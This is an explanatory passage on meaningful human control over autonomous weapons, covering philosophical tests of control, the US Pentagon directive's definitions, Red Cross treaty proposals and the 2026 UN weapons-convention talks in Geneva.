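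Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, looked for control in the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines behind an attack. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions:

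- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold him responsible for the effects.

We can test for tracking by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. If a family had walked up to the petrol pumps while the drones were in the air, nothing in the Russian arrangement would have changed, as far as the evidence shows, so it fails the test. An FPV drone with lock-on passes while the pilot is watching and the link holds, but fails for up to 18 seconds once the link is cut. The American nuclear bombers that turned back unless they received an order to continue passed unusually well, because a change of mind in Washington would have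 changed what they did even if the radio had failed.

The two conditions also help with cases in which nobody made a steering error. Commanders could have called off the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but nobody acted on an intelligence officer's doubts about the target. On the Delft account, control failed in the organisation, although every machine worked.

The V-1 passes the tracing test easily. Whether it passes the tracking test depends on whose reasons count. Hitler wanted to terrorise London, and the missile served that purpose well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so they would say it failed. But the two sides in a war rarely agree about moral reasons. An officer who thinks a city petrol station is a legitimate target will think the drone followed his reasons perfectly.

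Tracing is easier to check, and recent American evidence about it is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Each official worked on a different military AI project, and the projects included tools that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

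Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, if the people building a system don't know who will be watching it, it will be hard to find a person who understands what it can do.

Some writers accept that nobody can follow a fast attack as it happens and want commanders to deliberate beforehand. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) borrows from the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want or refuse in case they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would similarly record in advance what a weapon may do and under what conditions, and would answer for it. This would make tracing easier and give commanders time to deliberate. But patients often fail to foresee the situation they end up in, and a doctor then has to interpret what they wrote, whereas a drone without a link has no one to interpret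 its instructions.

Governments could instead set a minimum of human judgement that no gain in speed can override. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies can't choose targets at machine speed and keep their present oversight, so allied governments should agree now which judgements must remain human. A fixed list would be easier to check than a standard that varies with the situation. But an officer required to approve every target could comply by spending two seconds on each, so the minimum would also have to cover what he must know and how long he must have to decide.

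### The American directive

US policy defines autonomous weapons by who selects the target, and it sets a flexible standard for human judgement. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and security website Just Security, sets out the directive's two main definitions. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one can engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

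Most homing weapons are classed as semi-autonomous. The directive's glossary includes fire-and-forget missiles in this class, even those that lock on after launch, provided that their users rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the sensor will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous over an empty sea but not in a busy shipping lane. The classification depends on what the users did before launch, so a missile that hits an unselected ship, as the Exocets did, could still be semi-autonomous.

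An FPV drone with lock-on belongs to the same class, because the pilot selected the lorry. The directive bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets when communications fail. If a drone loses its lorry behind trees and follows a different one, it has arguably done what this rule forbids, even though its designers only meant it to find the first lorry again.

The phrase "specific target groups" makes the boundary less clear. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may look for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere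 within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. Any tank the drones find there might belong to another unit or be a burnt-out wreck.

The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how broadly the phrase could be read. If its operators selected the propane tanks at one named petrol station, a lawyer could argue that they had selected a specific target group and that the drone was therefore semi-autonomous. If they only told it to attack fuel tanks wherever it found them, it was autonomous, though the drone, its software and the three deaths would be the same in both cases.

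Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can also depend on how an army operates it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius, a drone that can find and track targets by itself. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision to attack. The drone could in principle run as an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one.

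### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It exempts some types from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended, or else stop or signal for further instructions. This is close to the view that control means choosing within limits.

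The central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Nobody has formally defined the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

There is a good case for a flexible standard, because no fixed rule would suit both a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles and a drone pilot following a car through a town. But an official who wants to approve a weapon can always say that the level of human judgement was appropriate, and an outsider has no measure by which to dispute it.

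Officials also describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. Just Security reads the policy as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon and has found no report that the United States has used one. It adds that the Pentagon has not said so directly.

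The policy is under revision. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that President Trump had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the new version was due in early September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it by late November, although it may have finished it. In November, Michael said there had to be "appropriate human judgment at every level", which closely follows the existing wording.

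Other decisions suggest that the Pentagon wants more autonomy. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September. The Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic in February, partly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and has since labelled the company a threat to national security.

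Some senators want Congress to write the standard into law. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define that phrase either. It would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's last update and isn't very worried about the new revision, thinks Congress could make a difference by requiring a person to make the decision to use force.

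### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does but draws very different conclusions. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises the ICRC's definition as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated them. They use sensors to detect features such as heat, shape, speed or movement and compare these with a stored target profile.

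The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A land mine fits this description even though it has no computer, because its user chooses the place and the trigger but not who will set it off or when. The ICRC counts mines as a rudimentary form of autonomous weapon, whereas the American directive excludes them.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC (2026) proposed the second ban again in a working paper in August. It also proposes limits on all other autonomous weapons, including a rule that they may attack only objects that are "military objectives by nature".

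Under the law of war, a tank is a military objective by nature, while a bridge can become one because of its location and a school if soldiers fire from it. Software can compare an object's shape with that of a tank, but a picture of a school does not usually show who is inside. The proposed limit would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, for which appearance is a fairly good guide. They could not attack a petrol station in a city, even if military vehicles refuelled there.

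This rule would significantly restrict armies. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine travel in ordinary vans and cars, and insurgents in Afghanistan used pickup trucks. An autonomous weapon could not attack any of these vehicles, though an army could still attack them with a piloted drone if the link to the pilot held.

The ban on targeting people rests on a similar point. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes a protected person, but his outline on a camera may hardly change. Critics reply that armies have always been allowed to shoot at enemy soldiers from a distance, often without a clear view, and that a machine might be no worse at noticing a surrender than a gunner two kilometres away. That may be true of some machines, but a commander can ask the gunner what he saw, while a drone without a link usually destroys its recording along with itself. The ban would also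 still allow many attacks that kill people, such as a drone strike on a lorry that kills the driver.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries and protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the possible contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

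The experts adopted their report by consensus at a session that began on 31 August and ran into the early hours of 5 September. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, examines how they describe the weapons. In their report, such a system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". It must be able to find, choose and attack a target, and kill someone in the process, without an operator intervening.

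Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the change matters. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they arguably operate together. In a modern network, a drone may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may check it and a third machine may fire, and the machines can swap these tasks between attacks. Under the new wording, it may be impossible to say beforehand which of them make up the weapon.

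Sari also points to the word "capable". If a system counts as autonomous whenever it could complete an attack by itself, the Altius would qualify even though its operators reportedly approve every attack. Under the American directive, such a drone can count as semi-autonomous because of how its users operate it. Governments that accepted both descriptions would have reason to disagree about how to classify it.

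The drafts also addressed the loophole in the phrase "specific target groups". The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft of last December, included a clause under which a weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Under that wording, telling a drone to look for fuel tanks would not have made it semi-autonomous. The ICRC called the description in the July draft workable and principled, and warned governments not to narrow it.

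The experts agreed on less about what control requires. In March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026), which combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the one campaigners prefer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the final report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but criticised Russia, the United States and others for insisting on cuts. The final version leaves out ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, and whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

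Removing design and development from the rules could have the largest practical effect. A drone that follows a marked lorry differs from one that chooses its own target mostly in its software, and investigators often can't tell from the wreckage which kind it was. Rules that apply only to a weapon's use have to rely on such evidence. Rules on design would let governments ask questions while the weapon and its documents still exist, although an army could refuse to answer.

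### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to ban or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

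Support had grown quickly. In September, 76 countries backed negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a little over half. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that by the end of the conference about 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any one country can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus.

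The talks ended at about 4:45 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that delegates crowded around Russia's representative before midnight to argue over a few words. According to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The procedural disputes also kept members from formally reviewing how well countries were applying the existing protocols.

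The compromise gives the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, expects the work to sort out which weapons the law of war already allows governments to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

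Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called this a significant achievement. Nakamitsu admitted that it fell short of the binding agreement that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that in October 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Three days after the conference closed, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

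Countries that oppose new rules argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. That law requires attackers using any weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. But it does not specify how much a person must know about a particular target before launching a weapon that will choose it, or how long that knowledge remains good enough. The countries with the most advanced weapons would also give up the most under a binding treaty, and they would have trouble checking whether a rival was complying.

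Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, in a forum where no single country has a veto. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested the UN General Assembly. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent. A group of willing governments negotiated it in 1997 after talks under the CCW had failed to produce a ban. Most countries joined, but the United States and Russia did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave because they fear a Russian attack.
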